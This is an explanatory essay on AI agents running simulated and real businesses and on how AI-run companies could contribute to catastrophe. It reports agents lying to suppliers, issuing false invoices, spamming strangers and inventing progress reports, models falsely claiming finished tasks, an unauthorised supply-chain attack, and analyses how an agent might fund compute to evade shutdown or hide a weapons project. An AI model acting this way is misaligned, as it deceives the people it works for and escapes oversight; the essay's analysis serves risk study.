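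Andon Labs fits a straight line to the record scores and finds that they rise by $822 a month. At that rate, the best model would need almost five more years to reach the human figure of $63,000. This is too uncertain to be a forecast, because the human figure is an estimate of what a strategy could earn rather than a result from people playing the game, and progress may speed up or level off.

The top models stay equally active throughout the year and find goods at good prices, either by bargaining hard or by switching suppliers. Model fees aren't much of an obstacle. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Sol earned $14,428 for $104 in fees, while a run with GPT-6 Astra cost $810. The same post reports that several models lied to suppliers, so a high balance doesn't mean the agent earned the money honestly.

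Newer models don't always do better. Claude Opus 5.5 earned $9,235, less than Claude Opus 5, and Claude Fable 5.1 earned only $5,422. Fable 5.2 earned $9,628 but came only twelfth. According to 新智元, it recognised the benchmark and recalled details from the paper about it, such as each product having a set price elasticity (how much sales change with price). When a supplier closed, it suspected a trap. Its orders were too small for wholesale discounts, and it paid about 40% more than necessary for its goods.

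Fable 5.2 was partly right, because the designers had arranged for suppliers to cheat and close. Its score therefore reflects its guesses about the test as well as its business skill, and may understate how well it would manage a shop it believed was real. But Andon Labs attributes only part of the poor result to caution, and the model also bargained weakly and had trouble keeping track of things.

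### When the market changes

Skyfall argues that models fail when market conditions shift, and it has built a simulation called MORPHEUS to test how they adapt. Many simulations reset after each attempt, but MORPHEUS never does, so an early mistake keeps affecting the company. gmagazine explains that conditions also keep changing enough that any fixed plan eventually stops being the best one. This design can expose an agent that has stopped learning, but it can't show how often real markets change that much, because the designers decide how quickly old plans go out of date.

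CEO-Bench is an independent check on Skyfall's argument. Its customers' preferences drift, the economy goes through cycles, and a competitor keeps raising the quality customers expect. When Chen and colleagues removed the competitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much better. That fits the argument, but removing a competitor makes a market easier as well as more stable. The simple program kept its prices fixed in the same changing market and still beat every model, which is evidence against the argument.

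An older experiment is closer to what Skyfall has in mind. In 2024 Entrepreneur described a simulated car company in which an AI designed much better cars than its human rivals, but failed when the organisers introduced a shock such as a pandemic. Current models are far more capable, so the result may no longer hold. The newer evidence supports a weaker claim than Skyfall's: a demanding, changing market reduces what agents earn and bankrupts many of them, but the best sometimes adapt well enough to make millions.

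When Chen and colleagues cut the simulation to 50 days, every model they tested still finished with less than its starting cash, so length isn't the only difficulty. Real start-ups often lose money in their first two months, so these losses don't necessarily show bad management, but the agents had been told to maximise their cash over the shorter period.

### Tests of office work

Other benchmarks test whether AI agents can do particular jobs within a company. TheAgentCompany, released in December 2024 by a team led from Carnegie Mellon University, simulates a small software firm with internal websites, files and a chat system. Its 175 tasks cover areas such as programming, finance and personnel, and some require agents to ask simulated colleagues for information. The best model in the original tests completed 24% of the tasks.

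The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests agents on 240 projects from real freelancers, including video production, architecture and game design. Evaluators judge whether a client would accept the agent's work. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Several generations of newer models have replaced the ones tested, so these scores are baselines and a poor guide to current ability. The gap between them still shows how much an agent's score depends on the standard, since finishing a defined task at a simulated firm is easier than delivering a whole project that a client would pay for.

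World of Workflows, another Skyfall benchmark, tests whether agents notice the side effects of their actions. It uses an office system with more than 4,000 business rules and 55 automated processes, so changing one record can set off changes elsewhere that the agent doesn't see. For example, an agent might move an employee to a new department and unknowingly cancel their access to the payroll. An agent running a company can't repair damage like this if it hasn't noticed it. AgentWiki's *World of Workflows Benchmark* gives success rates of 2% for GPT-5.1 and 6% for Gemini 3 Pro, both about a year old, when the agent also has to respect the system's constraints.

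The newest tests use more specialised work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks models on 206 tasks from fields including finance, law, chip design and software engineering. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering, so a company might do better using different models for different sub-agents. GDPx's designers chose the fields where they expect the most capable models to matter most and left out others, such as government and real estate, so a good average score doesn't mean that a model can do every job in an ordinary firm.

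*Introducing CEO Bench* (Weichsel, 2026) presents a test that gives agents all the paperwork from the first financial year of Cirrus Sleep, a fictional mattress and bedding company. There are more than 1,100 files, including accounts, contracts and personnel records. The test comes from the data company Turing and is unrelated to the Princeton benchmark of almost the same name. It is closer to the work of a finance department, where the answer to one question may be spread over a contract, an invoice and an email. But the year is already over, so the agent's decisions can't change what happens next.

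### What simulations leave out

The most obvious omission from these simulations is physical work. In Vending-Bench 2, the agent moves drinks into the machine by calling a tool. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes real machines in offices, where agents still chose the stock, prices and suppliers but could pay the company's staff to restock the machines. Simulations also leave out most legal work, such as registering the company, opening a bank account and answering a lawsuit. The two main simulations leave out hiring, although Skyfall AI's earlier theme-park game, described in its *Can current AI systems actually run a business?*, includes staffing.

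The other parties in a simulation may also be unrealistic. Language models play the suppliers in Vending-Bench, and Chen and colleagues object that such a supplier can reward an agent for promises that a real one would ignore. Part of a high score might then come from skill at persuading another language model. CEO-Bench mostly avoids this problem by using explicit rules for how customers behave. Its customers are harder to persuade with words, but they are also more predictable than real people, who may buy something for reasons the rules don't capture.

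Scoring only the final cash can reward an agent for running the company down. In its best run on CEO-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol had no customers left by day 420, and Claude Opus 4.8 lost all its customers midway through. Both did well on the leaderboard because the simulation ends on day 500 and counts only cash. An owner who expected the company to continue would judge these runs less favorably. Adding the value of the remaining customers to the score would partly fix this, but someone would have to estimate that value.

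The effects of a company's size are harder to simulate. UNLEASH (2026), a human resources publication, argues that Skyfall's plan to buy a tiny firm is feasible because such a firm has so little organisation. It has no middle managers to garble instructions and no team that has quietly stopped following a policy. An AI organisation would avoid some of these problems, since sub-agents don't need persuading as employees do. But it would still have to get the right information to the agent making each decision, and with more agents there would be more places to lose it.

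## Real businesses started or run by AI

Running a real business exposes AI agents to problems that simulations leave out, such as customers who trick them for fun, employees who arrive late, and laws they overlook. Since 2025, several groups have let agents start or run small businesses with real money. People helped in nearly all the longer experiments. An agent that pays someone to stack the shelves is no less autonomous, because a human shopkeeper may do the same. But the more often people have to overrule the agent's mistakes or take over jobs it can't do, the weaker the evidence that an AI can run the business.

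### A shop in Anthropic's office

For about a month in early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a version of Claude run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, which is now several generations old.

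The shop sold to real customers, and Andon Labs staff restocked it for an hourly fee. The staff also played the wholesalers without telling the agent, whose email tool couldn't send real emails.

Claudius lost money, and its net worth fell most sharply when it bought many metal cubes and priced them below what it had paid. An employee had asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted one too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking its costs. It also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind, although six cans cost $15 online. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

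Customers also talked Claudius into giving them discount codes and free goods. Anthropic employees got 25% off, although they made up about 99% of the customers. At that discount, an item needs a markup of a third to break even. When an employee questioned the policy, Claudius praised the point and said it would abolish the codes, but it was offering them again within days. This is more worrying than a single bad price, because the agent had made a sensible plan and didn't keep to it.

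The strangest failure began on March 31, when Claudius invented a conversation with a non-existent Andon Labs employee called Sarah. After a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees pointed out that it had no body, it tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security team. Eventually Claudius noticed that the date was April Fool's Day, made up a meeting in which security had explained the confusion as a prank, and went back to work. This recovery isn't very reassuring, since the agent replaced one false belief with another. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode.

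Anthropic thought that better tools and instructions would fix many of these problems. It also suspected that Claude's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests. Andon Labs had similar trouble with its other machines, and reported in August 2025 that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit "despite regular intervention" from its team.

### Why the shop improved

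By December 2025 Claudius had mostly stopped having weeks with a negative profit margin. It had two machines in San Francisco and had opened others in New York and London. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) attributes the improvement to newer models and new tools. Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5 replaced the original model. The agent got a system for tracking customers and orders, a stock list that always showed what each item had cost, and a browser for comparing suppliers. It could also send payment links, so it no longer had to order goods before collecting the money.

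Anthropic says mandatory procedures were among the most effective changes. Before quoting a price or delivery date for a new product, Claudius had to check both with its research tools. It then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but these were more realistic. Anthropic compares the procedures to bureaucracy in a human firm, where a checklist preserves what earlier employees learned from their mistakes.

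Dividing the work between agents helped in one case and probably not in another. In the first case, a second agent, Clothius, designed and ordered custom merchandise while Claudius concentrated on food and drink. Many of Clothius's products made a decent profit, including some tungsten cubes, although Andon Labs helped by buying a laser etching machine to engrave them. Anthropic attributes Clothius's success partly to the clear separation of roles.

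The other new agent, Seymour Cash, was the chief executive. It set Claudius sales targets and had to approve its financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the store credits, both of which gave up all the revenue from a sale instead of part of it. It approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. In one message, Cash gave a quarterly target of $15,000 and revenue so far of $2,649.20, but miscalculated the difference by $63.55. On some nights, the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning.

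Anthropic concluded that the business may have started making money in spite of Cash, its AI chief executive. Cash used the same underlying model as Claudius, so it shared many of Claudius's blind spots even though it held a more senior role.

The evidence can't show how much each change contributed, because Anthropic kept altering the set-up and had no second shop for comparison. Anthropic's employees, who were the customers, had also begun to tire of pressing for discounts, which would have raised profits even if the agent had learned nothing. A trial at the Wall Street Journal suggests that this mattered. Reporters there were not yet tired of trying to trick the system, which started with $1,000 and spent until it went broke. According to Futurism, its purchases included a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

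Claudius also still needed human help in its own office. An engineer proposed fixing the price of a large January onion order in advance, and both Claudius and Cash were ready to agree before another employee told them about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 American law that bans such contracts. After hearing about thefts from the fridge, Claudius offered an employee $10 an hour to work as a security guard. Claudius had no authority to make the offer, and the wage was below California's minimum. During a vote on what to call the chief executive, it mistakenly announced that an employee named Mihir had been elected chief executive. The people overseeing the project had to take back control.

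Even in the more successful phase of Project Vend, the AI agent Claudius had to check with a person before every purchase because it had no access to a payment interface. It therefore didn't run the business "with no human input", which is how Lichtenberg (2026) describes the project's premise in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*.

### Andon Market

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop on a San Francisco shopping street and put an AI agent called Luna in charge. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Luna got $100,000, a corporate credit card and a shop on a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. Andon Labs' founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, wanted to find out where an AI manager fails and didn't expect the shop to make much profit.

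Luna, an agent that used Claude Sonnet 4.6, had much more freedom than Claudius. According to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), it made nearly all the decisions about planning and stocking the shop. It chose the name, logo, interior design and goods, which included books, candles and art prints. It also advertised jobs on Indeed, interviewed applicants and hired two people. Andon Labs signed the lease, helped with permits and other legal matters that Luna struggled with, and formally employed the staff.

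Luna forgot to schedule anyone for the opening day, then contacted its new employees and persuaded one to come in at the last minute. It also didn't tell applicants at the start of their interviews that their only boss would be an AI. One applicant, Felix Johnson, asked whether he would ever speak to a human during the hiring process, and Luna told him he would not.

Four months later the shop had three employees and was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which draws on reporting by The New York Times. Employees had arrived late 27 times, and each time Luna replied with some version of "no worries". It had also approved every request for time off, including last-minute ones that forced the shop to close for lack of staff. When an employee needed a small advance on her wages, Luna offered to send the money through the payment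 app Venmo, although Luna had no Venmo account. It posted another employee's salary in a public channel and often messaged staff at night and on weekends.

Kaia Rivera, who opens the shop each morning, called Luna the most lenient boss she had probably ever had. She also said it forgets things, and "I have to boss the boss more than in a normal situation." Her experience suggests that some of the help Luna needed at Andon Market came from staff rather than researchers, which an owner looking only at the accounts would miss.

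The loss alone is weak evidence about Luna's skill, because a human manager might have lost money there too. Four months' rent is $30,000, nearly half of the $62,000 if Luna's budget has to cover it, and a new shop also has to buy fittings and its first stock. If a shop keeps half of each sale after paying for the goods, it has to sell $15,000 worth a month just to cover that rent. Closing the shop because everyone had the day off is clearer evidence of bad management, because it would have been a mistake at any rent.

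Luna's leniency also resembles Claudius's discounts, because in both cases the agent agreed to what the person it was dealing with wanted, at the owner's expense. Petersson finds it promising that Luna puts its employees' well-being first, but he told the Times that the experiment proves businesses shouldn't give AI full control.

### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs also put an AI agent in charge of a café in Stockholm. Google's Gemini lost $6,000 there before a GPT model from OpenAI replaced it, according to *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*, a summary of Andon Labs' work by the software company ZenML. The news aggregator Distill Intelligence reports that the agent, Mona, made 44,000 kronor (very roughly $5,000) in sales. Mona also closed business deals and hosted events, accepting a loss on one of them in return for exposure.

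These second-hand figures don't show whether the second model did any better, because sales are not profit and the two amounts may cover different periods. Andon Labs also stepped in to rescue the business by replacing Gemini, as owners do with failing human managers, so nobody could find out whether Gemini would have recovered or lost the rest of the money.

### Inventing a business

People chose the basic type of business for Claudius, a vending operation, and for Luna, a shop. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, the closest test so far to the one Suleyman proposed, each AI model thinks up its own businesses and competes with the others to earn the most profit from real customers. According to SnipVote's *Make Me a Million-Bench* (2026), a pair of AI-generated summaries from December, each business started with $1,000 and the trial lasted 77 hours.

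All 15 businesses lost money. The table adds up Andon Labs' figures for each developer's five businesses.

| Developer | Businesses with a sale | Total sales | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4 of 5 | 11 | $203 | $503 |
| OpenAI | 0 of 5 | 0 | $89 | $254 |
| Google | 1 of 5 | 1 | $256 | $311 |

Several of the businesses, such as Same Day Funeral Programs and Translated by Tomorrow, appear from their names to offer fast, made-to-order work. Santa Picked Up and Rescheck Desk sold the most, with four sales each.

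SnipVote identifies OpenAI's model as GPT-6.2 Astra, which lost the least because it avoided advertising. An agent that did nothing at all would have beaten it. Over a few days, ranking businesses by profit rewards caution more than skill, and the model with the most customers can easily come behind one with none. SnipVote credits Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with $698 in revenue, or about $63 a sale. If the losses are simply spending minus revenue, Claude's five businesses spent about $1,711, nearly four times as much as OpenAI's. (The same summary says that no other model earned revenue, but Andon Labs lists one sale for a Google business called ClearLoad.)

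Most human founders would also have little to show after 77 hours, so the losses don't prove that these businesses would have failed. The small number of sales is more informative. In Andon Labs' simulated vending business, where customers come to the machine, GPT-6 Astra turned $500 into more than $15,000 in a year of simulated time. Its successor had to find its own customers in the real trial and made no sales.

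Bottleneck Labs gave seven AI agents $300 and an unlocked computer each and told them to make as much money as possible (*7 AI models ran real businesses*, 2026). After 72 hours, the agents had earned nothing. They had spent about $360 on purchases, and running the models had cost about $2,800. Almost every agent chose to sleep most of the time, and one, Muse, paused for more than 40 hours straight.

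Some of the more active agents did more harm than the ones that slept. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from a public forum and sent them so much spam that someone complained publicly. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked them. It then used the payment company Stripe to invoice strangers for work it had never done. The false invoices totaled $12,431, and Bottleneck Labs voided them immediately. If anyone had paid, Qwen would have ranked first on a score based only on income.

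In 2025 the journalist Evan Ratliff founded HurumoAI, a start-up with AI agents as his co-founders and staff, and told its story in the podcast Shell Game and in Wired. The agents often did nothing until he prompted them, and they reported progress they had invented. When he joked about a company outing, they sent each other messages about it until they had used up the credits he had paid for. They did produce a working web app, Sloth Surf, which wastes time online on the user's behalf. However, Ratliff set the company up, kept the work going and had technical help from a student, so HurumoAI is evidence that agents can contribute to a start-up but not that they can found one.

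### Taking over a business that already has customers

Skyfall AI has bought three existing businesses, which avoids the search for a first customer. A network of agents called Steve-001 runs them. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that all three are small and digital. A human owner sets the direction and approves the most important decisions.

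Skyfall says that one business has increased its monthly revenue by 127.7%, another's revenue is 3% lower than when it was purchased, and the third is too new to judge. These are Skyfall's own figures, which it shared ahead of a product launch. The percentage also doesn't show how large the business is. Monthly revenue would rise by 127.7% whether it went from $1,000 to $2,277 or from $100,000 to $227,700. Higher revenue doesn't necessarily mean higher profit either, since a company can spend more on advertising than the resulting sales bring in.

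In July, Skyfall planned to buy one small company and double its revenue within six months. It now has three companies, which gives it more chances to report a success. If a small online business had a 30% chance (an invented figure) of doubling its revenue under any attentive new owner, and the three outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one doubling would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Skyfall's best result therefore needs to be compared with the results of similar businesses that people bought and ran themselves.

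Skyfall reports that during a website update, a growth agent gave a task to an engineering agent, which sent it back. They kept passing it back and forth because neither took responsibility and one lacked the access it needed. Steve-001 eventually changed its rules so that a coordinating agent now settles such disputes. If this is accurate, the system fixed a fault in its organisation as well as a single mistake, which Claudius failed to do with its discounts.

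Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes an agent that spent 24 hours running GutCheck, a simple iPhone app with 61 users. The agent had administrator access to a computer, a bank account, a payment card and unlimited model use. It made several legitimate improvements to the code, then spent most of the day looking for a way to reach new customers. By the end, the app had 66 users and no new revenue, and the agent's cash had fallen from $350 to $250.50. Bottleneck Labs was impressed by the agent's engineering but did not let it continue.

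### Buying, running and founding without rescue

None of these agents has shown that it can buy a company. Skyfall acquired the businesses that Steve-001 runs. Running a company well is not evidence that an AI could have found it, judged whether the seller's accounts were honest and agreed on a fair price.

The evidence for running a business is better. Project Vend made money in most weeks of its later phase, and Steve-001 may have done well with one of its three companies. But people approved the important decisions in both, and Anthropic's staff also had to rescue the Project Vend agents. Agents with more freedom to spend, such as those in Bottleneck Labs' trials, ran for only one to three days. No case shows an agent running a business profitably for a long time without being rescued, so nobody knows whether the agents that lasted for months would have survived without help.

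Agents can think of a business idea, put up a website and occasionally make a sale within days. None has made a profit that way in these trials. Luna got further by opening a physical shop and hiring its staff, but it relied on a lease that people had signed and $100,000 of their money.

Finding customers seems to be the hardest step. Claudius had an office full of curious engineers, Luna had a shop on a busy street, and Steve-001 took over companies that were already trading. When agents had to persuade strangers online to buy from an unknown business, 22 attempts produced 12 sales. Better coding won't necessarily solve this, because the agent running GutCheck could already improve its product but still didn't know how to sell it.

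## How AI-run companies could contribute to a catastrophe

The companies in these trials lost a little money and annoyed a few strangers. More capable ones could do much greater harm in three ways. A company could buy the supplies and hire the people that a weapons project needs. It could earn enough to keep a model running after the model's owner wants it stopped. Or many automated companies could together take over production and political influence, even if none of them did anything dramatic on its own.

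### A company behind a weapons project

A company can give an AI system with a dangerous plan the money, legal identity and physical labor it lacks. Someone registers or buys the company and funds it. The company orders materials and equipment in its own name and hires staff and contractors, each of whom sees only one part of the work. Someone then puts the parts together. The instigator could be a malicious owner using AI agents or, in principle, an agent acting without its owner's knowledge.

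The cult Aum Shinrikyo bought chemicals and equipment for weapons through businesses it controlled, but it needed members to run those businesses, and anyone who knows about a plot might reveal it. AI agents could do the buying, hiring and bookkeeping for one person, so their main effect would be to reduce the number of people who have to know the aim.

Contractors who don't know the aim can still become suspicious. If a project uses k outside suppliers and contractors, and each has an independent chance q of noticing something and reporting it, the chance that nobody does is

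P = (1 − q)ᵏ

If each of ten outsiders has an independent 10% chance of exposing the plan, the chance that it stays secret is about 35%. Dividing the work more finely gives each outsider less to notice, but it also adds outsiders. Going from five outsiders to 20 leaves the chance of secrecy unchanged only if each one's chance of exposing the plan falls from 10% to about 2.6%. Secrecy is harder still if suppliers tell each other about unusual orders, because they can spot a pattern that no single order reveals.

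The plan is most likely to fail when someone has to put the parts together. An agent can keep the whole plan in its files, but whoever combines the parts sees the whole project and needs the laboratory skill and judgement that novices lack. An owner who does this personally keeps the secret but faces the same obstacles as any other beginner. A skilled employee could do it but would probably understand what they were making.

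Bank and customer checks work better against an agent acting alone than against a person using agents. A bank has to establish who owns and controls a company before it opens an account. An agent has no identity to offer, but a human owner with a clean record can give their real name. The small profits of AI-run companies so far aren't much of an obstacle, since the owner can put in their own money, as Andon Labs did for Luna. Luna could also hire people. A lack of commercial skill therefore doesn't hold this route back, and better business agents would probably add less danger than a contract laboratory that never asked what its customers' orders were for.

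Authorised mock purchases, like the ones NIST is planning for DNA suppliers, could test whether AI-run companies can obtain goods that suppliers should refuse to sell them. This route to catastrophe would be more credible if agents working for newly registered companies regularly succeeded, and less credible if suppliers and laboratories caught most of the orders, even when testers spread them across several companies.

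### A model that pays for its own computing

An owner can normally stop an agent by cutting off its access to money or computers. To escape this, the agent would have to obtain a copy of its model, earn money, rent computers, install the copy on them, and keep it running when someone tried to remove it.

AISI's *RepliBench*, published in April 2025, tests skills of this kind. AISI identified these skills with a form of fault tree analysis, an engineering method that works backwards from a failure to the conditions that would cause it. Many of the tests simulate outside services, such as payment processors and cloud providers.

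| Skill | Example of a test | Results in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) | Copying weights to another server despite security measures | Struggled against more realistic defences |
| Obtaining money and computing | Opening a cloud account; passing an identity check | Good at using providers' websites and handling cryptocurrency; always failed the identity check |
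| Copying itself onto new computers | Installing a copy that can install further copies | Struggled |
| Persistence | Keeping control of a network of machines | Struggled |

The best of the seven models AISI tested scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and on nine of them in their hardest form. But AISI counted a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 6.7% of the time has an even chance of passing by that standard. A real agent might not get ten attempts, because a provider that notices a forged document can close the account.

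AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 groups. On these tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were still better at obtaining money and computing power than at copying themselves and persisting, and AISI thought them unlikely to replicate in real conditions. AISI's blog listed no newer replication results as of October 26, 2026, so the public figures are more than a year old. Current models would probably score higher, because models have since become much better at breaking into networks, which probably helps with stealing weights and keeping control of machines.

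The tests are better at ruling out replication than at showing that it is possible. A model that can't do one of the necessary tasks probably can't replicate, but a model that can do each task separately might still fail to do them all in sequence undetected. A failed test also may not show that a model lacks the ability, since some models in RepliBench claimed to have finished tasks they hadn't started, and others refused after noticing that the environment was simulated.

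RepliBench also says little about whether an agent can earn a living. Its tests of obtaining money include persuading simulated people to hand some over, which the models sometimes managed, but not running a business for months. Spreading by reinvesting profits is harder still. Let m be a copy's daily profit after paying for its computing, T the number of days it runs before someone shuts it down, and K the cost of starting another copy. Each copy can then pay for

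R = mT / K

new ones. With an invented profit of $20 a day and a starting cost of $1,000, a copy that lasts 30 days pays for 0.6 of a successor, so the copies die out. If each lasts 60 days, R is 1.2 and their number grows. Shutting copies down faster can therefore stop the spread without catching every one. If m is negative, the agent can't pay its own way however well it hides.

Steady profit is the condition AI agents are furthest from meeting today, because none has stayed profitable for long without people rescuing it. Even a profitable agent would depend on a developer if it paid that developer to use a model. To be independent, it would need its own copy of a model, so the first independent agent may well run on an open model rather than the most capable one available.

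An agent that couldn't earn money might steal money or computing power. The newest models have the skills to try, but theft gives the victim a reason to look for the culprit, which shortens T. Identity checks may also become easier to pass. AISI expected scores on its check to improve substantially as image generation improved, though its check was simple and many real banks do more. It also noted that a human helper would remove much of the difficulty. That helper need not be a criminal, since an owner who loses interest in a small, profitable online business but leaves its accounts open has given the agent most of what it needs.

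An AI-run business that supports itself is not in itself a catastrophe, and the harm depends on what the agent does. AISI's examples of what a replicating agent might do range from acting like a particularly bad spam bot to enabling costly cyberattacks. The agent's independence matters because nobody could easily correct it if it did something harmful. In December 2025 AISI had no evidence of models trying to replicate without being told to. Since then it has investigated why Mythos 5 pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack during one of AISI's own tests. Although the model was not trying to escape an owner, the incident makes it less reassuring that a model has not been told to replicate.

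This route would become much more credible if an agent in a supervised trial paid all its own computing bills for six months from sales to strangers, without anyone rescuing it. An agent that survived a cloud provider's efforts to remove it would be further evidence. The route would become less credible if newer models kept getting better at cyberattacks but still lost their machines whenever a provider looked for them.

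### The production web

Competition could also take control away from people, even if no AI agent escapes and no owner intends harm. If companies that leave more decisions to AI do better, their rivals would have to follow or shrink. Automated companies could come to trade mainly with each other, and people could lose income and influence until they can no longer take back the decisions they delegated.

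In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch (2021) describes a scenario in which software that advises managers becomes good enough to replace them, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Highly automated firms in materials, construction, property and utilities start trading with each other, and with factories whose robots can build almost anything. Eventually this "production web" needs nothing from companies outside it. Each firm roughly aims to maximise production, but its actual objective is encoded in trained parameters that nobody can interpret.

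In one scenario, people benefit from AI-run companies for years. Goods are cheap, and replaced workers retire on generous terms. The companies stop using banks, which are too slow for them, so regulators lose the payment records they relied on. Board members can't tell whether their own companies serve people or merely keep them content. Competition law doesn't help because it is based on harm to consumers, and prices are low. Price-fixing, which AI agents have tried in simulations, would be easier to prosecute. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't stop them. The companies then use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need to live.

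Critch retells the story with different details. In one version, AI replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports, but some countries loosen their rules to attract the firms, and stricter countries either do the same or lose importance. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that continues no matter who carries out each step. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant, who still get there if those at the front change places. Correcting or closing one company might therefore achieve little. Critch wants AI agents to have strong preferences against pushing people aside, but he also wants to reduce the competitive pressure.

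The variants make the idea clearer, but they are weak evidence that the process is robust, because Critch chose the ending each time. The story also passes quickly over an important step. It isn't obvious why firms owned by people would stop serving their owners if the AI chief executives do what those owners want. One answer is that the owners might order the change. A board that meets its AI chief executive every week may find that the meetings slow the company down, and cancel them to keep up with a rival. Every board might prefer that all boards kept the meetings, but a board that kept them alone would fall behind.

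### Why automated firms might win

Dwarkesh Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like* explains where the competitive advantage might come from. Patel, a podcaster who developed the essay with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, thinks people pay too much attention to how clever a single AI will be and too little to what AIs can do together because they are digital. An automated firm could copy its best buyer to every branch in an afternoon, while a human firm must recruit and train each new buyer. The automated firm could also train its other copies on what one had learned, so the branch in Lyon would benefit from the Leeds branch's experience with a bad supplier. In the opening, which Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025) quotes, Patel adds that AIs can be "evolved at unprecedented speed".

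Patel is only 25% confident that this roughly describes such firms, and he is discussing human-level AI. Copying also spreads faults, such as the blind spots that Seymour Cash shared with Claudius in Anthropic's shop. A company gains nothing by copying a manager that closes the shop because everyone asked for the day off. But if someone built a manager worth copying, rivals might have very little time to respond, so today's poor results imply less advance warning than they would if companies had to train managers one at a time.

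### From markets to politics

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that a slow loss of human influence could become permanent. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Consumer spending is about 70% of American GDP, and pay for work about 60%. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI did most of this work, governments and companies would have less reason to look after people, even if every AI system followed its instructions.

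Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less. They also expect losses of human influence in one area to cause losses in others, even if no one plans it. A company that grows rich through automation can lobby for rules that let it automate more, much as tobacco companies used their money to influence policy and public attitudes.

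Disempowerment can be relative, where people remain well off but direct a shrinking part of the economy, or absolute, where they can no longer secure basic needs. The first can happen without the second. For example, suppose two companies start at the same size. One reinvests all its profits and grows by 20% a year, while the other pays some to its owners and grows by 15%. After 30 years the second company is about 66 times its original size, but its share of their combined size has fallen from a half to about 22%. Its owners have lost influence but become very rich. For people to go hungry, something else would have to happen, such as automated firms outbidding them for land and energy, or governments ceasing to protect human property.

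### Owners, customers and regulators

Human shareholders might prevent this, because they can replace a board or demand that a company pay out its profits. Kulveit and colleagues respond with Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which started the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The example is better evidence for relative disempowerment than for absolute disempowerment, because many aristocratic families lost their political dominance but stayed rich for generations.

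Companies also need customers. They could sell more to each other and less to households, but household spending is so large that a shift on the scale Critch describes would show up in national accounts long before it was complete.

Regulation is a stronger objection because governments can force companies to keep people in charge. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue and restricting what AI systems may own. They expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps, because companies gain more from evading rules that cut deeper into their profits, and countries without the rules may grow faster. Having the state distribute AI's profits is also risky, because people would depend on a government that no longer needed them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also calls for much of the work to happen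 outside the AI systems themselves, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

These pressures are real, but people have sometimes overcome them. In 1987 competing countries agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, although it helped that industry could find substitutes. The argument's weakest assumption is that owners, voters and governments would all fail to take back control while they still could. Kulveit and colleagues explain why taking back control would be hard, but not why it would fail everywhere.

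### How slowly companies change

Others doubt that companies will hand decisions to AI quickly enough for this to happen soon. Narayanan, presenting his work with fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor in *AI as Normal Technology*, separates invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when many law firms adopt the tool. Narayanan and Kapoor think most advances in generative AI so far are inventions. They also suggest that AI without human oversight may make too many errors to be good business, in which case competition would favour companies that kept people in charge.

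Radiology supports those who doubt predictions that AI will replace human workers. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. According to Prospect, the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, later used more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and hired 55% more radiologists. Hinton has since withdrawn the prediction.

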